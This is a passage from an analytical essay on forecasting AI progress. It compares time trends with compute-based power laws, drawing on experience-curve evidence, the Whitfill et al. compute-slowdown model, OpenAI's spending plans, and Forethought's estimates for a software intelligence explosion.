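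Another difficulty is that Lu adds up compute over many years, while the scaling laws describe the compute that goes into one model. Lu argues that developers reuse older models and data, so each generation builds on the last. That is partly true, but a model trained from scratch doesn't benefit from the computation used to train its predecessor. The difference matters little in the long run, because the sum of an exponentially growing series grows at the same rate as its latest term.

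As evidence of how fast efficiency grows, Lu cites Nvidia's figure of a 45,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency over eight years, or about two doublings a year. But Nvidia is reporting on its own hardware, and the figure is for running models rather than training them. Lu acknowledges that the equation still needs testing against real data.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Other technologies have had the same pair of curves for much longer, with better tests. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an airplane fell as a power of the number already built. Wright's law generalises this to

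c = c₀·Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit and Z is cumulative production, often called experience. Every doubling of Z lowers the cost by the same percentage.

Moore's law was originally the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. In its generalised form, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, at a rate specific to that technology. If Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas under Moore's law their cost falls at the same rate however many are bought.

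Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws agree whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. The argument is the same as the conversion from compute to time, with production in place of compute. If cumulative production Z grows at rate r, the cost falls at rate b·r. Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which means b = 0.322, and production grows by 40% a year. Steady growth in production makes cumulative production grow at the same 40%, so the yearly cost factor is 1.4^(−0.322), or 0.897. The product gets about 10% cheaper each year, so its cost plotted against time would look like Moore's law.

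*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated all three quantities for 51 products and technologies. Multiplying each Wright exponent by the corresponding growth rate gives the predictions below. The rates are logarithmic, so −0.121 means a product gets about 11% cheaper each year.

| Technology | Growth rate of cumulative production | Wright exponent | Predicted cost trend | Measured cost trend |
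| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar modules | 0.318 | −0.380 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| Transistors | 0.582 | −0.849 | −0.494 | −0.498 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.634 | −0.680 | −0.431 | −0.446 |
| Beer | 0.146 | −0.235 | −0.034 | −0.036 |
| Laser diodes | 0.824 | −0.270 | −0.222 | −0.293 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | −0.071 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The first four agree closely. Laser diodes and wind turbines agree less closely, and their cumulative production grew much more unevenly from year to year.

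Some technologies also have a cost floor. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) found that turbines for onshore wind power have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, while the cost of installing them and of the remaining equipment shows no long-term decline. If both trends continue, onshore wind power would cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and could not fall below about $35. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the price of coal has fluctuated for over a century without a trend, so cheaper power plants could not bring the cost of coal-fired electricity below the cost of the coal.

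Both cases have the same form as a scaling law with an irreducible loss, but an energy analyst can look up the floor, which is the cost of installing a turbine, rather than estimate it by fitting a curve.

### How well the two laws forecast

Hindcasting is a good way to test a forecasting rule. The tester picks a past year, fits the rule only to data from before that year, and compares its forecasts with what happened next.

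*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. The laws included Wright's, Moore's, one in which only the current year's production matters, and a few combinations. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its extra variable gave it more freedom to fit noise, and its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

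The errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured the size of each error on a logarithmic scale and took its square root, which rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, from data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The spread in errors between technologies was about ten times the gap between laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology is than from choosing the right curve.

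Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked more closely at the errors of Moore's law, using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. In the simplest version, the expected squared error after τ years is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from having estimated the trend wrongly. For solar modules K is about 0.15. With five yearly changes to go on, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is a factor of 2.3. With 40, it is a factor of 1.7.

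Actual forecast errors were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths followed roughly the same distribution. They could then attach probabilities to forecasts, such as a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

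Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws using five yearly changes for each forecast, and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Even this small advantage came from a test that favored Wright's law by using the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Such simple rules have an impressive record, but on a favourable sample. The 51 technologies come from a set that Farmer and Lafond selected because they had improved significantly, and most of the data come from published studies of experience curves. Coal has no long-term price trend, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. The tests show that technologies already improving tend to keep improving at about the same rate. They also concern the cost of a fairly constant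 product, which is easier to define than progress in AI.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

Suppose that experience and the passage of time both reduce costs:

log c = constant − b·log Z − a·t

If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then log Z is itself a straight line in time, and the formula becomes

log c = another constant − (b·r + a)·t

The data then determine only the sum b·r + a. In the earlier example, where production grows by 40% a year, a yearly fall in cost of about 10% could come entirely from experience, entirely from time, or half from each. All three explanations fit the past equally well and give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing by 40% a year. If growth slows to 10% a year, costs fall by 3% a year if experience was the whole cause, by 6.7% if it was half, and by 10.3% if it had no effect.

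Ups and downs in production mostly don't help separate the explanations, because adding up production over many years smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows by about 10% a year and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. In their data on methanol, production growth varied by about 8 points and the growth of cumulative production by less than half a point.

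Steady growth can produce a Wright exponent even where experience plays no part. Isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, became about 4% cheaper a year while its cumulative production grew by only about 2% a year. Wright's law can match this with an exponent of −1.68, which implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 69%, but the nine years of data cover less than a third of one doubling. The growth figure depends on a guess about how much isopropyl alcohol had been made before the data begin.

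Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains this with a model by Nordhaus. Suppose costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and demand grows by another 5% a year on its own. Production then grows by 10% a year. A regression of cost on experience gives an exponent of −0.5, or a 29% fall in cost per doubling of experience, even though experience has no effect on cost in this example.

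### What breaks the tie

Separating the effect of experience from that of time requires a period when production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, so orders rose very fast and later fell. Ford, for example, began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September, but output dropped steeply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling even as monthly output shrank, which suggests that cumulative production mattered more than the current rate.

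The study used three datasets, and each gives an estimate of how much of the fall in cost a plain time trend accounts for:

| Data | Coverage | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of labour per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% |
| Cost per unit at two dates | 523 military products | 60% |
| Contract price indices | branches of the War Department | 54% |

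In the labour data, hours per unit seemed to fall by 20% with each doubling of experience when the regression included only experience. The figure fell to about 14% when the regression also included a time trend and compared monthly changes rather than levels. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally.

That is probably the best available answer, but it is rough. The war weakened the correlation between experience and time, but it was still between 0.59 and 0.86 in the three datasets, compared with over 0.9 in earlier data on chemicals. Different assumptions about production before the war could raise the share of the time trend to about 70%. The results for contract prices are also fragile, since the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. The "time trend" also covers everything that experience doesn't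 capture, including research done elsewhere.

The forecasts of Moore's law and Wright's law would also diverge if growth slowed, as it will have to for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. The highest figure is nearly twice the Moore's law forecast, but the difference is still small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

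AI researchers can vary compute while holding the date fixed, an option aircraft makers lacked. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues did this by training small and large models in the same month with the same methods. The exponent for loss therefore doesn't depend on two trends that happened to coincide, so it is reasonable to combine it with a new assumption about how fast compute will grow.

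The trends in time horizons and ECI scores have no such protection. They follow the best models as companies release them, and later models have generally had more compute, better algorithms and more reasoning training all at once. The exponent of 0.86 that links time horizons to compute is a ratio of two growth rates, like the −1.68 for isopropyl alcohol. It reproduces the past exactly, but a forecaster can't use it to predict what would happen to time horizons if compute grew half as fast.

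## What happens if compute grows more slowly

An exponential in time and the matching power law in compute give different forecasts once compute leaves its trend. Suppose the time horizon has doubled every seven months while compute grew fourfold a year. One forecaster assumes that the seven-month doubling will continue whatever happens to compute. Another uses the equivalent power law in compute, with its exponent of 6/7. Five years later, they expect the horizon to have grown by these factors:

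| Growth of compute from now on | Exponential in time | Power law in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-fold a year | 380 | 145,000 |
| 4-fold a year | 380 | 380 |
| 2-fold a year | 380 | 20 |
| none | 380 | 1 |

The power law gives a more pessimistic forecast than the exponential only if compute growth slows, and it would give a much more optimistic one if compute growth sped up. The published debate is about a slowdown.

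### A model in which compute drives everything

Deciding between the two forecasters takes a theory of how compute lengthens time horizons, and Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker proposed one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their horizon equation is

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. A·C is therefore effective compute, and F can be any smooth function. Their research equation describes how algorithms improve:

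dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute a laboratory uses for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in A takes more experimental compute than the last.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate g, the rate of algorithmic improvement settles at (λ/β)·g. If algorithms improved faster than that, the difficulty of finding ideas would grow faster than the supply of experiments could offset, and improvement would slow down, while the reverse would happen if they improved more slowly. At the current pace of compute growth, this adjustment takes only months.

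Now let training compute grow at the same rate g. The horizon then grows at the rate

γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues add two observations, that horizons and research compute have both grown at roughly constant rates. For both to be true, γ must have stayed constant while effective compute rose by several orders of magnitude, and the only function with a constant γ is a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

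The derivation is correct, but the causal part of the conclusion depends on the research equation, which assumes that nothing improves merely because time passes. Data from a period of steady growth can't rule out that algorithms improve at a fixed yearly rate regardless of compute, just as such data can't distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The power law is easier to test, because researchers can compare models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks.

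Thirty data points were fitted with parallel straight lines on log-log axes, one line for each combination of model family and benchmark. The lines could differ in height but shared one slope, which accounted for 90.6% of the variation that the heights left unexplained (an R² of 0.906).

The points levelled off somewhat at the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. To correct for this, the team used Chinchilla's formula to calculate each model's loss, then replaced the model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached that loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

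The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Using the ratio of past growth rates, 0.86, as the slope would make it seven times as long. Better algorithms can explain the gap if they multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, the team calculates, but that figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the adjusted points still bend slightly. A curve whose slope falls with scale fits a little better, with an R² of 0.972, but its extra parameter would help it do so anyway. More importantly, the test doesn't address the research equation. It compares models trained with the same algorithms, so it can't measure how much more slowly algorithms would improve if laboratories ran fewer experiments.

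### If research needs more than compute

An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the research equation. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third, and assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because training compute also affects the horizon directly.

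A more demanding check assumes that algorithms improve 3.5-fold every year regardless of compute. With a γ of 0.45 and training compute growing fourfold a year, this must also give a doubling time of seven months, because the team derived the 3.5 from the past trend. If compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by only 26%.

| What improves algorithms | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves | New doubling time |
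| --- | --- | --- |
| experimental compute alone | 50% | 14 months |
| experimental compute and staff | about 45% | about 13 months |
| the passage of time alone | 26% | 9.5 months |

All three assumptions fit the steady growth up to 2025. Even under the last one, progress slows noticeably, because part of it comes from training compute in any case. None of them allows for AI systems that do the research themselves, because the paper assumes that compute, not labour, limits research.

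### The forecasts for one-month tasks

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used the research compute of one company, OpenAI. They reconstructed its past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the computing power a dollar buys would improve at its past pace throughout. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

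The model then predicts that AI agents will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than on the old trend. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes only two years later.

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. For example, suppose horizon growth falls to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 then arrives in 2032, three years late, and one due at the start of 2030 arrives in 2036, six years late.

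The delays grow if returns to compute also diminish faster than a power law implies. With the bending curve from the Llama and Qwen data, the one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. So a slight bend that the test could hardly detect matters more than the choice among the three research assumptions.

### OpenAI's plans have grown

The dates also depend on OpenAI's plans for the end of the decade, which have changed considerably since the paper appeared. In September 2025, OpenAI was projecting $350 billion for server rentals through 2030 and planning to add $100 billion (Gill, 2025). In February 2026, its target for total compute spending was about $600 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026). By July the figure was about $750 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and an OpenAI presentation from the same month gave $856 billion.

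Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may not be comparable with February's. The announced figures have not always risen, either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of a $1.4 trillion commitment before OpenAI announced the $600 billion target.

The model depends on the yearly growth of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. In autumn 2025, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A few months later, it planned to spend $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027, and a total of nearly $440 billion through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Digital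 Today, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts spending on research compute in 2028 at $121 billion.

If these numbers belong to one series, they leave about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030 together, or $111 billion a year. Spending would roughly double in 2027, nearly double again in 2028 and then stop growing. Compute would still grow as hardware improved. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then under the model the horizon would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

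The new plan is larger but still flattens at about the same date as the plan the paper used. The training budget for 2026 is 1.7 times what OpenAI expected in autumn 2025. OpenAI's research compute and horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so in the model 1.7 times the compute gives a horizon roughly 1.7 times as long. That puts progress five months ahead when the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 18 months ahead when it doubles every two years. If the same ratio held into the next decade, the projected date for a one-month horizon would move from 2033 to 2031 or 2032, still well after 2029.

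### Longer lead times

Epoch AI gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, and would rather fund a tenfold step, see whether the resulting models earn money, and then decide whether to fund the next. Each step takes longer to build than the last. A laboratory can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Expansion on the scale of $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years.

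Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Those dates imply that the value of the stock grows about 1.5-fold a year on average instead of 2.2-fold. With the same 1.5-fold improvement in hardware, compute grows 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon would then double every ten months, a much milder slowdown than the one in OpenAI's projections.

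There is little sign of either so far. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9, according to company figures in Tom's Hardware. The planned rise in training costs, from about $9 billion in 2025 to $32 billion in 2026, is even steeper.

Spending in 2026 is a weak test of the lead-time argument. Companies began work one to three years ago on many of the data centres now opening, and Epoch AI itself expected that laboratories could raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking compute from other uses. It also acknowledges that companies can sometimes build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects typically take a year or two.

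A lack of funding could slow compute growth before construction limits do. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on track to use it up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. It would need more money at about the time its research spending is due to peak.

### Horizons sped up while compute did not

The best evidence against a fixed link between compute and horizons comes from 2024 and 2025. METR's January 2026 update put the horizon's doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those rates are somewhere around tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old seven-month trend. In the proportional model, doubling the growth rate of the horizon requires doubling the growth rate of compute, from fourfold to 16-fold a year, but OpenAI's compute capacity, at least, continued to triple each year.

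A common explanation for the acceleration in horizons is reinforcement learning. Laboratories had used little of it on language models, so they could increase it very quickly without increasing their total compute faster than before. On this view, the acceleration is temporary. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, perhaps in 2026 or 2027, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and horizons go back to growing at roughly their old pace.

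The paper's equations allow for a temporary boost of this kind. The proportional rule holds if training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, but a laboratory can change the shares. If it doubles the share of training from 10% to 20% and cuts experiments to match, then with the paper's constants the horizon eventually becomes about 30% longer with no extra compute. A laboratory can do this only a few times before it runs out of experiments to cut.

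The other explanation is that progress depends less on compute than the model assumes. If laboratories can find methods that greatly lengthen horizons for a small part of their budget, they may find more of them after compute growth slows. Time horizons can't show which explanation is right, because METR's tasks don't give reliable values beyond 16 hours. The ECI has kept its faster pace since 2024, which is slight evidence against an early return to the old trend. But compute growth hasn't slowed yet, so this doesn't show what would happen if it did.

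### A straight line in time, or a model of its causes

Forecasters disagree about whether to model inputs. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with METR's exponential, replaces each calendar date with the effective compute available then, and extrapolates the time horizon against that compute. The reasoning is that limits on chip production, investment, energy or recruitment could slow the growth of inputs and therefore the trend, while AI systems that speed up research could accelerate the trend.

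Defenders of the plain exponential accept that the trend would break if investment collapsed or AI took over much of the research. Otherwise, they expect a straight line on METR's chart to forecast better than a model that tracks each input. They cite semiconductors. In an informal comparison ending in 2010, chip progress followed the calendar year slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment, and much more closely than it followed yearly revenue and investment. In 1990, a forecast based on investment might well have been less accurate than one that simply extended Moore's law.

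An obvious objection is that if a huge fall in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. Defenders of the trend answer that some progress has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, and that the forces speeding up and slowing down a trend roughly cancel unless one becomes very large. That could be true of chips before 2010, but we can't use it to estimate how large a slowdown AI could absorb.

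The example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cumulative chip production grew almost exponentially, so a small difference in fit between Moore's law and Wright's law means little. The years after 2010 are more informative because investment slowed. Cumulative investment would probably predict progress in those years better than time would, but investors may have invested less because Moore's law was already slowing.

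Chipmakers lower costs through accumulated manufacturing experience, whereas a model's time horizon depends partly on the compute used in its own training run. The Llama and Qwen results support this direct effect of compute, which a pure time trend leaves out. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about algorithms.

The wartime production data, in which experience and time contributed roughly equally to falling costs, are the closest thing to a natural experiment on that question. If compute and time also contributed equally to better algorithms, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by about 38%, and the horizon would double every 11 months. The analogy between armoured cars and algorithms is loose, but 11 months seems a better central guess than either 7 or 14. The choice among these estimates hardly matters for the next year or two, because data centres already under construction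 largely determine how much compute there will be. Anyone who leaves compute out of a forecast for the 2030s is assuming either that its growth will continue or that slower growth won't matter.

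## What happens if progress raises its own inputs

The forecasts so far treated compute and research effort as external inputs, with investors paying for chips and laboratories hiring researchers. But AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, and their revenue helps buy more chips. When output feeds back into input like this, a power law can produce faster growth than any exponential, even if each step is harder than the last.

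### One equation, three kinds of growth

Suppose that the speed at which x grows is itself a power law in x:

dx/dt = k·x^p

For any p other than 1, it helps to look at x^(1−p) instead of x. By the chain rule, x^(1−p) changes at the rate (1−p)·x^(−p)·dx/dt. Putting k·x^p in place of dx/dt cancels the powers of x and leaves (1−p)·k, which is a constant. So x^(1−p) moves along a straight line from its starting value:

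x^(1−p) = x₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t

If p is below 1, the line rises forever, and x grows as a power law in time with exponent 1/(1−p). If p is 1, the original equation becomes dx/dt = k·x, and x grows exponentially. If p is above 1, 1−p is negative, so the line falls and reaches zero at a finite date. At that date x becomes infinite, so the growth is hyperbolic. The simplest hyperbolic formula, y = a/(T − t), is the case p = 2.

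Here are three values of p, each with x starting at 1 and initially growing at a rate of 100% a year (k = 1):

| Years | p = 0.5: (1 + t/2)² | p = 1: e^t | p = 1.1: (1 − t/10)^(−10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 25 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 9 | 30.25 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite |

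After one year, the hyperbola is less than 6% ahead of the exponential. The time it takes the hyperbola to reach infinity is also very sensitive to p. From this starting point, it takes 1/(p − 1) years, which is 10 years for p = 1.1 and 100 years for p = 1.01. Growth with an exponent barely above 1 is therefore practically exponential for several decades.

### When AI does the research

The research equation from the debate on compute slowdowns has the same structure:

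dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is again algorithmic efficiency, but E now includes people and AI systems as well as experimental compute. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so β is probably positive for AI too.

How A grows then depends on where the effort comes from:

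| Source of effort | Growth of A over time |
| --- | --- |
| a fixed number of people | power law, t^(1/β) |
| a staff that grows at a steady rate n | exponential, at rate (λ/β)·n |
| AI, if λ is below β | power law, t^(1/(β−λ)) |
| AI, if λ equals β | exponential |
| AI, if λ is above β | hyperbolic |

The AI rows assume that E grows in proportion to A. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. Replacing E with A turns the research equation into dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ), so p = 1 − β + λ. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, p is 0.5. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, p is 1.1 and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

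β is positive in every row, so diminishing returns alone can't tell a forecaster whether progress will slow down or speed up. They do undercut a famous argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out, the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

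Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this race with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to eight months.

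The work per doubling rises in both versions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general, where each improvement can take more work than the last but less calendar time.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought calls the ratio λ/β the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Because r also applies to human researchers, we can estimate it from past data. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

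| Field | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought relies most on image recognition because it is the field closest to today's AI. The last row is a very rough estimate that divides a typical 28% yearly gain in algorithms by a 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

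Forethought then raised its estimate because these studies leave out improvements after the main training run and capabilities that older systems lacked. Each of these might double r. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought cut to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for their experiments, and a software-only explosion would not. Both adjustments are judgement calls of about a factor of two, so they matter more than the difference between 1.4 and 1. The final range doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1 for AI.

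The two sides look less different in the first year than one might expect. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. Forethought thinks this may be roughly as fast as AI improves now from hardware, spending and software combined. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite improvement after about 100 days.

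### The compute objection

Most AI ideas need testing, and tests need compute. Critics of the software explosion argue that, with a fixed stock of chips, extra AI researchers would soon be queuing for them. Economists often model such limits with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this application, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the thinking done by people or AI, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so no amount of thinking can raise Y above a ceiling. With α = 0.5 and today's pace and compute both set to 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

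| ρ | Highest possible pace of software progress |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI used an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing, which limits progress to about six times today's speed. Near that limit, effort in the research equation stops growing, so A returns to a power law in time and progress slows.

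Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing is a poor guide. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while the explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but not of having smarter or faster ones. Finally, research depends on experiments, and compute is only one ingredient in them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

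A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that greater efficiency doesn't make more of them possible. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments possible with the world's compute has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply, yet algorithms have kept improving.

That is a good reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are a hard limit. It is weaker evidence about a world with fixed compute, because laboratories' compute for smaller experiments grew rapidly throughout those ten years. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what could go wrong, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms, which raise A, help only until A reaches T. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that algorithmic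 gains so far have been greater at large scales, though perhaps only because researchers who expected more compute every year had little reason to look for other kinds.

There is little direct evidence on ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, and calls its numbers very tentative.

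### How strong the loop was in 2026

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Before that, a 1% gain in A raises research effort by less than 1%, so the loop is weaker. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's strength by multiplying three numbers. If the product exceeds 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or compute.

The return to research is again λ/β, which during steady growth equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues count both compute and staff as effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1.

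The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency comes from Epoch AI's data. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or 15 points when it grows tenfold, and an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency should have the same effect. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, the ECI would rise by about 16 points annually, fairly close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured.

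There are hardly any data on the third number, the effect of capability on research effort. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, the product of all three exceeds 1 when each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, well short of 15%. The product is then about 0.56, compared with 1 for Forethought's fully automated laboratory with r = 1. Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

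Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is based on engineers' own impressions. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would amount to 19% a point, and the loop would already be above the threshold. The result also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and put the loop above it. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the ECI, though, because together with fourfold growth in compute it would add about 24 points a year. The most reasonable reading of the numbers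 is that the loop hasn't reached the threshold yet, but they can't show how far off it is.

### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

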